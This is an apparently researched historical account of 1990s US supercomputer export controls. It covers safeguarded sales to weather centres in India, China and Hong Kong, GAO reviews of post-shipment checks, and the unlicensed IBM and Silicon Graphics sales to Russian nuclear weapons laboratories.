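The last comparison, from Outlook India, is the most favourable to Param. The Param 10000, a much later model than the 1993 machine in Auerbach's report, took 4 minutes 50 seconds to run a forecast that took the Cray 15 minutes. Unless the test used only a small part of the Param 10000, the 1993 machine cannot have been anywhere near 28 times as fast as the Cray on weather codes. Param may have done better on problems that divide more easily among processors. But weapons calculations use similar methods to weather models, so the weather results are a reasonable guide to what India's weapon designers lacked.

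India's laboratories still wanted American machines. In 1996 the head of the computer division at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built Anupam, confirmed that the centre had long planned to buy a Cray for "high-speed jobs" and said its parallel computers would need modification for that work. This supports Milhollin's view that the controls had kept something useful from India, at least for a few years. The gap later closed, and Anupam-type machines were among those that replaced the weather centre's Cray. By then the Bangalore institute also had an American supercomputer, which Digital Equipment shipped in 1996, according to US officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998).

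## Safeguarded sales to China, Hong Kong and Russia

The United States approved a Cray for a weather bureau in New Delhi, which seemed a safe place for it because the bureau ran only one program. It later approved Crays for weather work in China and Hong Kong as well. But the CIA found that nuclear weapons researchers had been using a computer at a weather centre in Beijing.

### The Cray approved for China in 1993

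In November 1993, just before the first Chinese-American summit since the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the United States allowed the sale of an $8 million supercomputer to China. A dispute over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan had blocked the sale until then. Whitaker (1993), in *US lifts ban on sale of computer*, described the approval as a gesture to improve the atmosphere. The machine was a Cray for weather analysis, according to *Russia, China, and Supercomputers*, a Stanford University student project.

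Neither account describes the safeguards, but the Chinese buyer probably signed a safeguard plan, because the 195-MTOPS threshold for one was still in force and a Cray at that price almost certainly exceeded it. Among the Cray models of the time, Goodman and colleagues listed the small Y-MP/EL at 133 to 532 megaflops and the larger M90 at 666 to 2,664. A megaflop is roughly one MTOPS.

Such licences were exceptional. In January 1995 the Commerce Department adopted rules under which it would generally deny supercomputer applications for China and attach safeguards to any licence it did issue. The House Select Committee chaired by Christopher Cox described this policy in *High Performance Computers* (1999), part of its report, and counted 23 licences for computers above 2,000 MTOPS between 1994 and 1998.

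There is less evidence about the 1980s, when China could buy mainframes, the large commercial computers of the day, but hardly any supercomputers. Schneider (1997), under secretary of state until 1986, testified at a June 1997 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997). Johnston quotes him as saying that end-user verification had been "a routine feature of advanced technology exports to China in the 1980s" and that the government had since abandoned it. Schneider was speaking of advanced technology in general, but his remark would cover mainframes, since by 1988 exporters needed a licence to send computers of 12.5 MTOPS or more to most destinations.

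The House Select Committee disagreed, reporting that China had traditionally refused such visits despite American efforts since the early 1980s. Clinton administration officials likewise said that China had routinely denied inspections to the Bush administration, according to Salon's *Clinton administration failed to monitor China's use of missile-technology exports* (1998). Those officials were defending their own record, but the Republican-led committee had no reason to help them. American officials may have routinely required verification in the 1980s but rarely been able to enforce it, or Schneider may have been thinking of checks by exporters.

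### Weapons research at a Beijing weather centre

In August 1994, nine months after the Cray's approval, CIA analysts reported that nuclear weapons work had taken place on a Galaxy-II computer at the National Meteorological Center in Beijing. A military institute in Changsha had designed and built the computer, and the meteorologists had been using it since October 1993.

The Office of Scientific and Weapons Research's *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research* (1994) judged it most likely that Chinese weapons scientists were testing programs at the computer centre before their own institute received a Galaxy-II later that year. American weapon designers often do the same with a new type of computer. It was less likely, but possible, that the Chinese scientists were doing design work. The centre was relatively open and its computers were networked, so there would have been some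 risk that other researchers, including foreigners, would notice.

The analysts estimated the Galaxy-II's rating at 400 to 500 MTOPS, about the same as a Western workstation costing less than $100,000, but judged it adequate for both weather forecasting and nuclear weapons modelling. The weapons scientists would gain significantly more from diverting a Cray at the same centre than from using the Galaxy-II, and safeguards could detect the diversion but not prevent it.

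This passage suggests that the Cray approved in 1993 was meant for the centre, although the released text does not mention that sale. The government published the report in 2003 with heavy redactions, and a second review in 2018 left the redactions nearly unchanged, according to The Black Vault's *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how strong the evidence of weapons work was.

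If the analysts were right, placing a supercomputer in a weather centre was a much weaker safeguard in Beijing than in New Delhi. The Indian centre had turned away aircraft and missile engineers, while the Chinese one had evidently let weapons researchers in. Forecasting took at least four to six hours a day on the Galaxy-II, which could have left as many as 18 to 20 hours for other work. A faster Cray would have left even more time after the same forecast. A cap on processor time, one of the conditions on Commerce's 1996 list, would have limited other work better than a rule reserving the machine for weather, provided that someone outside the centre read the logs.

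A Cray would have let Chinese meteorologists share programs with colleagues abroad, since most of the world's weather centres used one. The analysts rated a Japanese supercomputer a distant second choice because its users would need more time and money to develop software. The exporter could have used the Chinese centre's dependence on American software and support to press it to comply.

### The observatory in Hong Kong

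Hong Kong returned to Chinese rule in 1997, and its weather observatory later bought a Cray SV1 from Silicon Graphics, which had acquired Cray in 1996. Tech Monitor described the arrangements in an undated article, probably from mid-1999. The article mentions a recent report to Congress about China's theft of American nuclear secrets, evidently the Cox committee's report, published in May 1999.

The US government required the observatory to keep the computer behind a glazed wall and film it with closed-circuit television 24 hours a day. Only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior scientific officer in weather forecasting, could not, though no officer of his rank had ever been barred from the observatory's equipment before. "I can see it, but not touch it," he said. He understood the reason, and said a computer that could model the atmosphere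 could model anything, even a nuclear bomb.

The US government had reason to treat Hong Kong as a route to mainland China. In 1996 a Texas company, New World Transtechnology, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory. Prosecutors had also accused it of trying to send another computer to China through Hong Kong, according to the House Select Committee.

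The glass and the cameras could show an unauthorised person entering the room, but not which program an authorised officer was running. Only logs or an inspection of the programs could show that, and the Tech Monitor article mentions neither. The observatory also planned to use the Cray to develop new weather models, so its logs would have been less regular than those of a centre running one fixed forecast.

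Limiting access to a handful of people partly made up for this, because only they could have submitted a run. The restriction also made the computer less useful. If Chan wanted to test a model, he presumably had to ask a cleared colleague to run it, and the safeguard then depended on whether that colleague understood the program.

### What Goodman and colleagues proposed for Russia

Soviet scientists had little experience of safeguarded Western supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues, three of whom were Russian, wrote that Soviet users had been forced to rely almost entirely on Soviet-built computers. Western governments had assumed that Soviet agencies would try to divert advanced technology, and had relied very little on their cooperation. Any Western machine supervised by foreign monitors was therefore an exception, and Goodman and colleagues describe no such site. They acknowledged that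 their own proposals were riskier than anything governments had so far permitted.

Their paper, for a joint meeting of the American and Russian academies of sciences, dates from 1992. Johnston puts it in 1991, but it cites an article from August 1992. Co-author Ivan Sofronov headed computational mathematics at the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory, so he would have known what a weapons calculation looked like. His laboratory also had an obvious interest in faster computers.

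Goodman and colleagues proposed a staged plan because very strict safeguards, with Westerners controlling everything at a site, would never give the Russians a chance to show that they would behave well without supervision. They wanted governments to take small risks first and larger ones as trust grew. They admitted that Russia had become harder to supervise. In Soviet times, Western governments had doubted Moscow's willingness to prevent diversion but never its ability. By 1992 Moscow seemed more willing to prevent it but less able to, because organised crime was strong, institutes were desperate for money, and no civilian agency controlled the use of imported supercomputers.

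The plan had three parts, which could advance at different speeds: the work done on the machine, the institution that ran it, and the controls. Goodman and colleagues sorted the work by its military value:

| Military value | Examples | Proposed approach |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Drug design, genetics, astronomy, banking | Start here |
| Indirect | Weather, oil and gas, combustion, nuclear fusion | Relax controls more slowly, but concentrate effort here |
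| Direct, with economic value | New materials, semiconductor design, vehicle dynamics | Explore with more caution |
| Great, with little economic value | Hiding vehicles from sensors, tracking submarines, cryptography | Leave out |

They put weather forecasting in the second group, which they considered less safe than drug design and banking. The United States had therefore begun its sales to India, and then to China, with work that these specialists would have approached more cautiously. They concentrated on the second group because Russia's economic recovery depended on work such as oil exploration.

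The safest arrangement was a computer in the United States or another NATO country that Russians could visit or use remotely. The next safest was an international centre run by governments or by a body such as the United Nations, whose staff would choose and supervise projects. Companies such as Boeing and Chevron could also import computers for their joint ventures in Russia and take responsibility for any diversion. The riskiest arrangement was a centre run only by Russians. Goodman and colleagues could not say in general whether a Russian state institute or a private Russian firm would be safer, because the government might help to prevent diversion but a private firm would probably have weaker ties to the military.

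### Two routes to a Russian supercomputer

In one of the two worked examples, a Russian team would first learn to program a Western parallel machine at a Western university, write its programs on workstations in Russia, and then test them on the Western machine alongside foreign colleagues. The team would get a small version of the machine in Russia, under joint supervision, only after completing these steps. Each year without a violation would bring more processors, memory, storage or software.

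The other example was a shared computer centre at a Russian university or an institute of the Academy of Sciences:

1. Western export officials and the manufacturer would have exclusive control of a low-end machine, which would run Western programs or specially approved Russian ones.
2. Russian and Western scientists would use it for joint projects, overseen by an international commission.
3. The centre would gradually admit more users and more kinds of work.
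4. The centre could then get a more powerful machine, take over more of the monitoring, drop the requirement for Western partners, or admit qualified students.

The commission would include the main researchers, the manufacturer, a Russian monitoring agency and Western export officials. Goodman and colleagues wanted researchers from both countries on it because researchers would understand the programs, while guards and engineers might not.

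They also relied on the researchers' personal interest in keeping the project going. But if reporting a colleague's forbidden run could close the centre or delay its next upgrade, every researcher had a reason not to report it. The export officials on the commission did not share this interest, but they were less likely to understand the program.

Logging would continue after the hard controls ended. Western systems managers would collect the logs on site at first, but later the machine could send them automatically, by satellite or another link, to monitors elsewhere. This would have spared Russia the permanent foreign presence that India had found so objectionable, while still letting the United States see who was using the machine.

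### What each buyer stood to gain

The arrangements differed most in what the buyer could still hope for after delivery:

| Site | Who ran the machine | Who could use or enter it | Gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi weather centre, from 1989 | Indian staff | Weather staff, apparently with Cray's representatives present | The machine, and hope of an upgrade |
| Weather service in China, approved 1993 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | A Cray compatible with those abroad |
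| Hong Kong Observatory, about 1999 | Apparently its own cleared officers | A handful of cleared officers, on camera | A long-awaited Cray |
| Shared Russian centre, proposed in 1992 | Westerners at first, Russians later | Approved projects at first, a wider circle later | Regular upgrades, more users and a share of the monitoring |

The three weather services got most of the benefit when the computer arrived. After that, the United States could threaten to withhold maintenance, spare parts or the next licence. The Russian plan spread the benefit over years, so a violation at any point would have deprived the centre of something it still wanted.

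China had even less reason to comply. The 1993 sale had depended on diplomacy over missiles, and the House Select Committee observed that China lost little by resisting inspections because exports kept rising. The 1996 rule also let civilian buyers in China import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence or a safeguard plan. The committee counted 146 unlicensed machines above 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 1997. *China Exploits U.S. Computer Advances* (Laris, 1999) reports that American companies delivered 191 high-performance computers to China in 1998.

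One Silicon Graphics computer went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the 1997 hearing, the academy had worked on long-range missiles and uranium enrichment. The academy offered the machine to all the major scientific institutes in China. In Hong Kong, by contrast, a senior forecaster could only look at his observatory's Cray through glass. The Chinese government replied that it had bought its large American computers through normal trade, for weather forecasting, earthquake protection and other research.

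The same rule undercut the plan for Russia, which was still a proposal when Johnston described it in 1998. Yearly upgrades would have been a strong incentive to accept supervision in 1992, but by 1996 a civilian institute could buy a machine rated at 36 times the 1992 threshold without any supervision. The weapons laboratories still faced a stricter limit, but neither of the worked examples offered them a supervised machine. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* reports that in October 1996 the Clinton administration refused their bid to buy American supercomputers. Two of the laboratories, including Sofronov's Arzamas-16, got American computers anyway, without a licence.

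## Checking the machines after delivery

A safeguard plan could let American officials read a computer's logs, visit at short notice or have the exporter monitor the work remotely. By 1998 the Commerce Department was doing none of this. Its officials told GAO that they may once have reviewed logs but no longer did, that they had made no short-notice visits, and that the exporter was ultimately responsible for monitoring a safeguard plan. The government still carried out post-shipment verifications, which were visits to see the machine after delivery.

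### What a visitor looked for

The Commerce Department usually sent two export enforcement agents from the United States, who spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. On these trips they also checked prospective buyers and explained American rules to local businesses. Elsewhere, a commercial officer from the American embassy or consulate made the visit. Britain, France and Germany checked the machines themselves and passed on the results, and did not admit American inspectors.

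Commerce's guidelines, which GAO described in September 1999, covered three different questions:

| Question | What the visitor looked for | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the machine there? | Serial number, signs of an upgrade, and the new address if the buyer had resold it | Strong, for the day of the visit |
| Who uses it? | Remote users and their purposes, military ownership, links to weapons work, security too strict for a commercial site | Partial, since much of it came from the host |
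| What does it compute? | Whether the use matched the stated purpose | Weak, since visitors did not normally examine programs or data |

A check counted as "favorable" if the visitor saw the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence, or with the standing permission for unlicensed sales. A machine could pass while running a forbidden calculation if the visitor saw no sign of it. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal such work, partly because the visitors had no training in computers. Experts could have determined how a computer was being used from its internal data, but that would have been costly and intrusive. GAO concluded that the checks had "reduced value", although they assured the government that nobody had moved the machine.

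### Few checks before 1998

GAO had already criticised export licensing in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), which reviewed licences for civilian goods that could also help make nuclear weapons. The United States had approved more than 1,500 such licences, mainly for high-speed computers, for export to eight countries with suspected nuclear weapons programmes. Weaknesses in the interagency review had let a number of sensitive applications through without the Energy Department seeing them.

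Officials checked the buyer beforehand in only a small proportion of licensing decisions, and GAO found some of those checks misleading. The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan* describes one case from GAO's review. In March 1988, the US embassy had to investigate a prospective computer buyer located on the premises of a military facility, but its officials did not go there.

Visits were still rare when the 1996 rules let exporters sell much faster machines without a licence. Over three years, embassy staff made 20 post-shipment checks on digital computers worldwide, and Commerce's special teams made 19 visits to high-performance computers in 1997. China refused GAO's auditors access to one of the three Beijing sites they asked to see, and Russia wanted more notice for one site than the auditors' schedule allowed.

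### Ten days to object

In 1997 American computers turned up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and with a military user in China, all without a licence. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which the president signed that November. The House did not create the Cox committee until 1998, although McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the act as partly a response to that committee's report.

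The act required advance notice of sales to tier 3 countries, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) put this requirement into practice from 3 February 1998. An exporter who wanted to sell a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer filled in the ordinary licence form and marked it as a notice. Within 24 hours of registering it, the bureau passed it to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. These agencies had nine days to object in writing, and Commerce could object too. If any of the five objected, the notice became a licence application; otherwise the exporter could ship on the eleventh day.

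Officials could pause the review of an ordinary licence application while an embassy investigated the buyer, but they could not pause the review period for a notice. An agency with doubts had to object within that period or let the sale go ahead. Even if no agency objected, an exporter who knew that the buyer did weapons work still needed a licence.

GAO counted the results up to 19 March 1999:

| Country | Notices | Objections | Licences then granted |
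|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 9 |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 0 |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| All countries | 938 | 101 | 16 |

The arms control agency raised 59 objections and the Defense Department raised 55. The Energy Department raised none, although the Commerce Department noted that agencies often did not object once another agency had. Of the arms control agency's 39 objections to sales in China, 29 concerned telecommunications organisations that it thought had close ties to the military.

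An objection usually ended the sale. Commerce denied six of the 101 applications and returned 79 without action, either at the exporter's request or because it had not supplied enough information. In some cases the exporter sold the buyer a machine below 2,000 MTOPS instead. All 16 approved licences required a safeguard plan, barred resale without permission and made the exporter verify delivery and installation.

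Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received high-performance computers without a licence. GAO took this as evidence that the notices worked. Commerce replied that the nine amounted to only 2.6% of the earlier unlicensed exports. Agencies objected to four of the nine buyers, all Indian, because of the sanctions that followed India's nuclear tests in May 1998, so these cases are weak evidence of how well exporters had judged their customers. The exporters had treated the other five buyers, four in China and one in Israel, as civilian, but agencies suspected them of military or weapons links.

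The procedure worked only if the government knew something about the buyer. According to a November 1998 Defense Department study cited by the House Select Committee, reviewers assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. The study also warned that a foreign buyer could have an American agent submit the notice, and the agent could truthfully say it knew of no military use. A buyer could later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS without another notice. The bureau's rule covered parts that an exporter knew would take an older machine past 2,000 MTOPS, but the exporter might not know, or the machine might already be above that level.

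### A visit to every machine

The act also required Commerce to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a tier 3 country on or after 18 November 1997, whether licensed or not. Congress set no deadline for these checks. The exporter had 30 days after shipping a machine to report the user's name, address and contact person, and the machine's model or serial number.

The GAO report gives the results for the first year:

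| Country | Machines exported | Checked | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 14 others | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

Commerce checked 27% of the machines overall, but 52% of those outside China. It told Congress that all 104 checks were favourable. This left out a visit which found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently illegally, because Commerce had opened an investigation and classed the check as incomplete. If that check had been included, the results would have been unfavourable for about 2% of the machines checked.

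The pace of the visits suggests they were superficial. In fiscal year 1998, Commerce's teams made five trips to Russia, Israel, Egypt and India, which account for 85 of the 104 completed checks. If the teams made nearly all of those 85 checks, they averaged about 17 a trip, or more than one each working day, on top of their other duties. They would have had time to read a serial number and question the host, but not to study a scientific program.

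Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. When GAO asked for evidence, Commerce could not name any other checks that had suffered, and it had no analysis of when the task would become impossible. In that first year the main obstacle was access to China, which had 187 of the unchecked machines and where Commerce considered it futile to ask. About 90 other checks were planned or awaiting action at an embassy. At the same pace, five or six more trips would have covered them, or somewhat more because the machines were spread over many countries.

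### How many machines China had

Published counts of American computers in China differ widely, partly because some include sales that may never have taken place:

| Period | Machines above 2,000 MTOPS | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to September 1997 | 77 | Exports without a licence |
| 1996 and 1997 | 146 | Exports without a licence |
| November 1997 to November 1998 | 191 | Exports reported to Congress |
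| First three quarters of 1998 | 434 | Machines "to be exported" |
| February 1998 to March 1999 | 442 | Notices that drew no objection |

The 146 and 434 come from the House Select Committee, and the other figures come from GAO. The committee added 23 licences approved since 1994 and concluded that China might have received 603 machines. Its 434 probably counts proposed sales, because it is close to GAO's 442 cleared notices and more than twice the 191 actual exports. Adding those 191 to the earlier 146 gives about 340 machines by November 1998, though this double-counts some shipped in late 1997 and omits some licensed sales. Most of the machines were fairly slow for the category, with about 77% below 4,000 MTOPS, according to the committee.

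Before June 1998, China allowed no checks on these computers, citing its sovereignty. Officials could sometimes learn who had a machine in other ways, as they did with a Sun Microsystems computer in 1997. According to the committee, Sun's Hong Kong reseller first sold it to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but it was resold before delivery and went to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute in March 1997. The reseller described the new owner as an educational institute.

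Frank Deliberti, a senior Commerce enforcement official, learned of the sale and asked the American embassy in Beijing about the institute. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties. Later the ministry told the embassy that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, reportedly part of the military's science and technology commission, and that the end-use statements were fictitious. The ministry also said the institute did not exist, although McLoughlin and Fergusson call it a weapons research facility run by the Chinese military. Sun got the computer back that November.

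A visitor to Changsha would probably have found the computer at the address where the seller had delivered it. The deception was about who owned the computer, which the visitor could not have learned from its serial number.

### The agreement of June 1998

In June 1998 China agreed to permit some visits under an arrangement between Commerce and its trade ministry that was not legally binding. The two governments kept the text secret. The House Select Committee, which reviewed it, called the terms "wholly inadequate" and listed China's conditions:

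- American requests did not bind China.
- China decided whether and when a check took place.
- A Chinese ministry carried out the check, and American embassy staff could attend only by invitation.
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

The committee added that even a visit that met these conditions could verify only where a machine was. Because of the six-month limit, a buyer could also wait until the visits ended and then move the machine or give it to someone else.

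Commerce defended the arrangement. Iain Baird, a senior export official there, said that Chinese officials made the checks in the presence of the American commercial attaché. GAO said the arrangement allowed the United States to conduct checks itself under certain conditions. The Clinton administration agreed with the committee that American officials needed to see how buyers used licensed computers, but said that no country would accept unannounced visits. It also thought that visiting every site, regardless of the buyer's business or how often officials had already been there, would be ineffective and wasteful.

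The first results supported the committee's criticism. By November 1998 Commerce had completed one check in China. The 190 machines it had not checked fell into three groups:

- 105 had arrived before the arrangement took effect, and China refused visits to them.
- 82 had arrived later but without a Chinese end-user certificate, which the arrangement required for a visit.
- For three, a request was awaiting action at the embassy.

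The 82 certificates were missing partly because Commerce had not told exporters to obtain them. A new rule required certificates for computers above 2,000 MTOPS shipped after 11 February 1999. This weakened the committee's prediction that China would never permit checks on machines sold without a licence. The certificates could still cause delays, since the Chinese office that issued them reportedly had five staff.

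### How the duty shrank

In July 1999 the administration proposed raising the notice threshold for exporters from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. The change would take effect after a six-month wait required by law. At first, Commerce still had to visit and check every machine above 2,000 MTOPS, including many that even a military buyer would soon be able to import without a licence.

Congress removed that mismatch in October 1999 by linking the verification threshold to the notice level, as McLoughlin and Fergusson explain. After that, whenever the president raised one, the other rose too. The notice level reached 6,500 MTOPS in early 2000 and 12,500 that August. About 85% of the high-performance computers exported in 1996 and the first nine months of 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, so the first increase alone would have exempted most machines of that generation.

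In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, testified that the backlog of older visits was about 700 inspections. Some involved computers too slow to still need controls. Congress had told the president in 1999 to seek a more open system of checks in China, but Garcia said the Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses. In January 2001 President Clinton had recommended that his successor seek repeal of the 1998 requirements, but the House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

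### The audit of 2004

Commerce used the same kind of visit for other sensitive goods, and in January 2004 GAO reviewed how well the visits worked. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and completed 428 checks, equal to about 6% of the licences. Nearly all of the licences carried conditions. GAO read the reports of the checks, surveyed the agents and followed up with 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

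Agents rated 82% of the checks favourable, but in 62 of these, nearly a fifth, no agent had seen the item. Some agents had gone only to the importer's office and accepted its word about the customers who used the goods. In Russia, an importer of thermal cameras passed even though all but one of the cameras were out in the field when the agents came.

Many companies had never seen the rules they were supposed to follow. Only five of the 25 had a copy of their licence conditions, and nine said American officials had not asked about compliance. When GAO asked one Indian company for the conditions, the company produced its sales contract. Commerce required exporters to pass the conditions on, but did not say they had to do so in writing. A buyer who had signed a safeguard plan was more likely to know the rules, because the plan listed them.

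Of the 35 agents surveyed, 26 replied. About two-thirds said they could easily assess compliance for digital computers, a larger share than for chemicals or software. This contradicts what the weapons laboratories had told GAO in 1998. The agents may have been thinking of conditions they could see, such as a machine's location, rather than the work it was doing.

An unfavourable check had little effect. Commerce put the company on a confidential watch list, which led to closer scrutiny of later applications but did not rule out another licence. A senior official described an unfavourable result as the opinion of two individuals. Commerce officials said that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a check, although their database did not record how cases began. Commerce disagreed that the visits gave only limited assurance, but generally accepted GAO's recommendations to train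 the agents, have them check compliance with the conditions and give buyers those conditions in writing.

Better preparation helped inspectors on a visit to China in February 2003. Engineers from Commerce and the Defense Department first spent a day learning about the semiconductor manufacturing tools covered by a licence, then examined the equipment and concluded that the company had complied. The visit also shows that China sometimes admitted American specialists, despite the restrictions the House Select Committee had described. But a supercomputer would have been harder to check by inspection, because its hardware looks the same whatever program it has been running.

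## The IBM and Silicon Graphics sales to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories

In the autumn of 1996, American computers reached Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories without export licences. Arzamas-16, in the closed city of Sarov, is Russia's equivalent of Los Alamos. Chelyabinsk-70, in Snezhinsk, is closer to Lawrence Livermore, and its official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, does not mention weapons. Without licences, neither laboratory had accepted a safeguard plan, and American officials had no right to visit the machines or read their logs. The two cases therefore provide evidence about how companies and governments screened buyers, but hardly any about whether safeguards worked.

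### The applications that Washington turned down

Russia signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and its weapons designers wanted fast computers to check warheads they could no longer test. IBM and Convex, a Hewlett-Packard subsidiary, applied for licences to supply the laboratories. According to press reports that GAO cited in April 1997 testimony, the computers' stated purpose was to monitor pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere.

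In the early summer of 1996 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to the US energy secretary to complain about the restrictions. He also asked to discuss a more powerful computer, the Convex SPP 2000, which could reach 22,275 MTOPS. When the secretary asked how Russia would use the machines, Mikhailov answered that the SPP 2000 would help maintain the nuclear stockpile and that the weapons laboratories would use the others for civilian work. American officials would have had to believe that the laboratories would keep weapons work off some fast computers while openly seeking another for that work.

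According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the United States was discussing joint projects with Russia under the test ban, but only unclassified ones that would not help Russia design or improve weapons. In October 1996 the Commerce Department returned the licence applications without action, telling the exporters that it had too little information about the end use. This was formally neither an approval nor a denial, but it blocked the sales. In December the State Department told the Russian ministry that the exports were inconsistent with American policy. Officials had 36 possible safeguards to choose from that year, but they did not try to make the sales acceptable with a safeguard plan.

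### How IBM's computers reached Arzamas-16

The fullest account of the IBM case is the Justice Department's statement of July 1998, reprinted in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998). In early 1995, IBM's Moscow subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd., began negotiating with Arzamas-16, whose agent was a Russian company, Jet InfoSystems. The subsidiary knew that the laboratory did research on nuclear explosives. In February 1996 IBM applied for a licence to sell the laboratory one RS/6000 model 9076-304 computer. IBM planned to ship the machine from Germany, so it also needed a German licence, but in May the German government said it would not approve the export.

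At about the same time, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet InfoSystems, about a network of smaller RS/6000 computers joined by a fast switch. The subsidiary arranged for employees of Arzamas-16 to examine such a network at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 RS/6000 model 591 computers, two switches and related equipment for about $1.5 million, knowing they would go to the laboratory. That November, Ofort ordered a seventeenth computer, a model 9076-308, which cost about $600,000 with its related equipment.

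The subsidiary told IBM's headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to court papers described by Miller (1998) in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales*. But a Russian who worked for IBM helped install at least 16 of them at Arzamas-16.

Amanda DeBusk, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Miller that the subsidiary started hiding its sales after officials turned down its licence application. The dates suggest that the German refusal prompted this. The Ofort talks began around the month Germany refused, and the 16 computers had left for Russia before the Commerce Department answered IBM.

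IBM had made the computers abroad using American technology, so they needed an American licence even though they never passed through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained this when it penalised two of the intermediaries.

### Four servers for Chelyabinsk-70

In September 1996, Silicon Graphics shipped four Power Challenge L servers to Chelyabinsk-70 for about $650,000. Two had eight processors each and two had four. The company sold them through Catalyst Silicon Solutions, a Canadian firm that distributed its products in Moscow, according to the Risk Report's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. Silicon Graphics did not apply for a licence. It used the standing permission that the 1996 rules had introduced for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries, but that permission did not cover weapons laboratories.

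According to a statement that Silicon Graphics (1997) issued in February, the buyer had said it would model the atmosphere and the spread of radioactive pollution in earth and water, and study the safety of nuclear power plants. Silicon Graphics accepted this description and shipped the servers. But when IBM and Convex had given much the same purposes in their licence applications, government reviewers had decided they needed to know more.

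Silicon Graphics had several ways to find out what the institute did. In May 1995 the Commerce Department's export bureau had published *The Russian Defense Business Directory*, a guide for exporters, which listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and included no civilian products. Johnston notes that the institute's website also described its work on nuclear explosives. The company had a sales office in Moscow with Russian staff. In *Testimony* before a House subcommittee, Milhollin (1997) said that the company's competitors knew the laboratories were sensitive customers and that The New York Times had reported Hewlett-Packard's application. Even the stated purposes, which mentioned radioactive pollution and nuclear power, should have led someone to ask what else the institute did.

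Silicon Graphics said it had obtained the statement of use and checked that the institute was not on the Denied Parties List (Diamond, 1997, *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*). That list names people and companies that have lost their American export privileges, usually for breaking the rules, so a weapons laboratory that had never broken them could easily be absent. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Diamond that the law required exporters to know their customers and that the company should have called the department if it was unsure. The export manager of Hewlett-Packard's Washington office told the Risk Report that his company would have applied for a licence for "that type of buyer".

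### The minister's announcement

American officials learned of the sales when Mikhailov announced at a press conference on 13 January 1997 that his ministry had acquired four Silicon Graphics computers and an IBM machine for simulating nuclear explosions. Silicon Graphics sent the Commerce Department a memorandum about its sale on 15 January, which supports the January date, though some accounts put the announcement in February. Most of the dates below come from the Justice Department's statement and from charging letters that the Bureau of Export Administration sent to the companies and a shipping agent.

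| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1996 | Germany refuses IBM's export; talks with Ofort begin at about this time |
| 22 September 1996 | Silicon Graphics ships four servers to Chelyabinsk-70 |
| 24 September 1996 | IBM's German company sends 16 computers to the Netherlands |
| 3 October 1996 | The 16 computers leave for Arzamas-16 |
| Mid-October 1996 | Commerce tells IBM it will not grant the licence |
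| November 1996 | An IBM employee helps to install the 16 computers; Ofort orders another |
| 27 December 1996 | The seventeenth computer leaves Germany for the Netherlands |
| 5 January 1997 | Silicon Graphics ships memory upgrades to Chelyabinsk-70 |
| 13 January 1997 | Mikhailov announces the purchases |
| 21 February 1997 | The seventeenth computer leaves the Netherlands for Arzamas-16 |

On 30 September 1996, GAO gave Congress its statement about Russia's request. By then Silicon Graphics had already shipped its servers, and IBM's 16 computers were with a freight forwarder in the Netherlands.

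The last line of the table is more damaging. IBM's seventeenth computer left for the laboratory more than five weeks after the minister had announced the purchases, three days after Silicon Graphics had publicly acknowledged the American investigation, and one day after RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that Moscow had offered its full cooperation. Nobody stopped the shipment, although it passed through a NATO country and was handled by the same freight forwarder as the first.

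Mikhailov's description of the IBM purchase does not match the court record. He described a single RS/6000 SP capable of 10,000 MTOPS, and press reports put its price at $7 million. The prosecutors found 16 smaller computers and one SP, worth about $2.1 million in total, and the SP was still in the Netherlands when he spoke. He may have been describing the 16 linked computers as one system, or announcing a machine that had not yet arrived.

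### How fast the machines were

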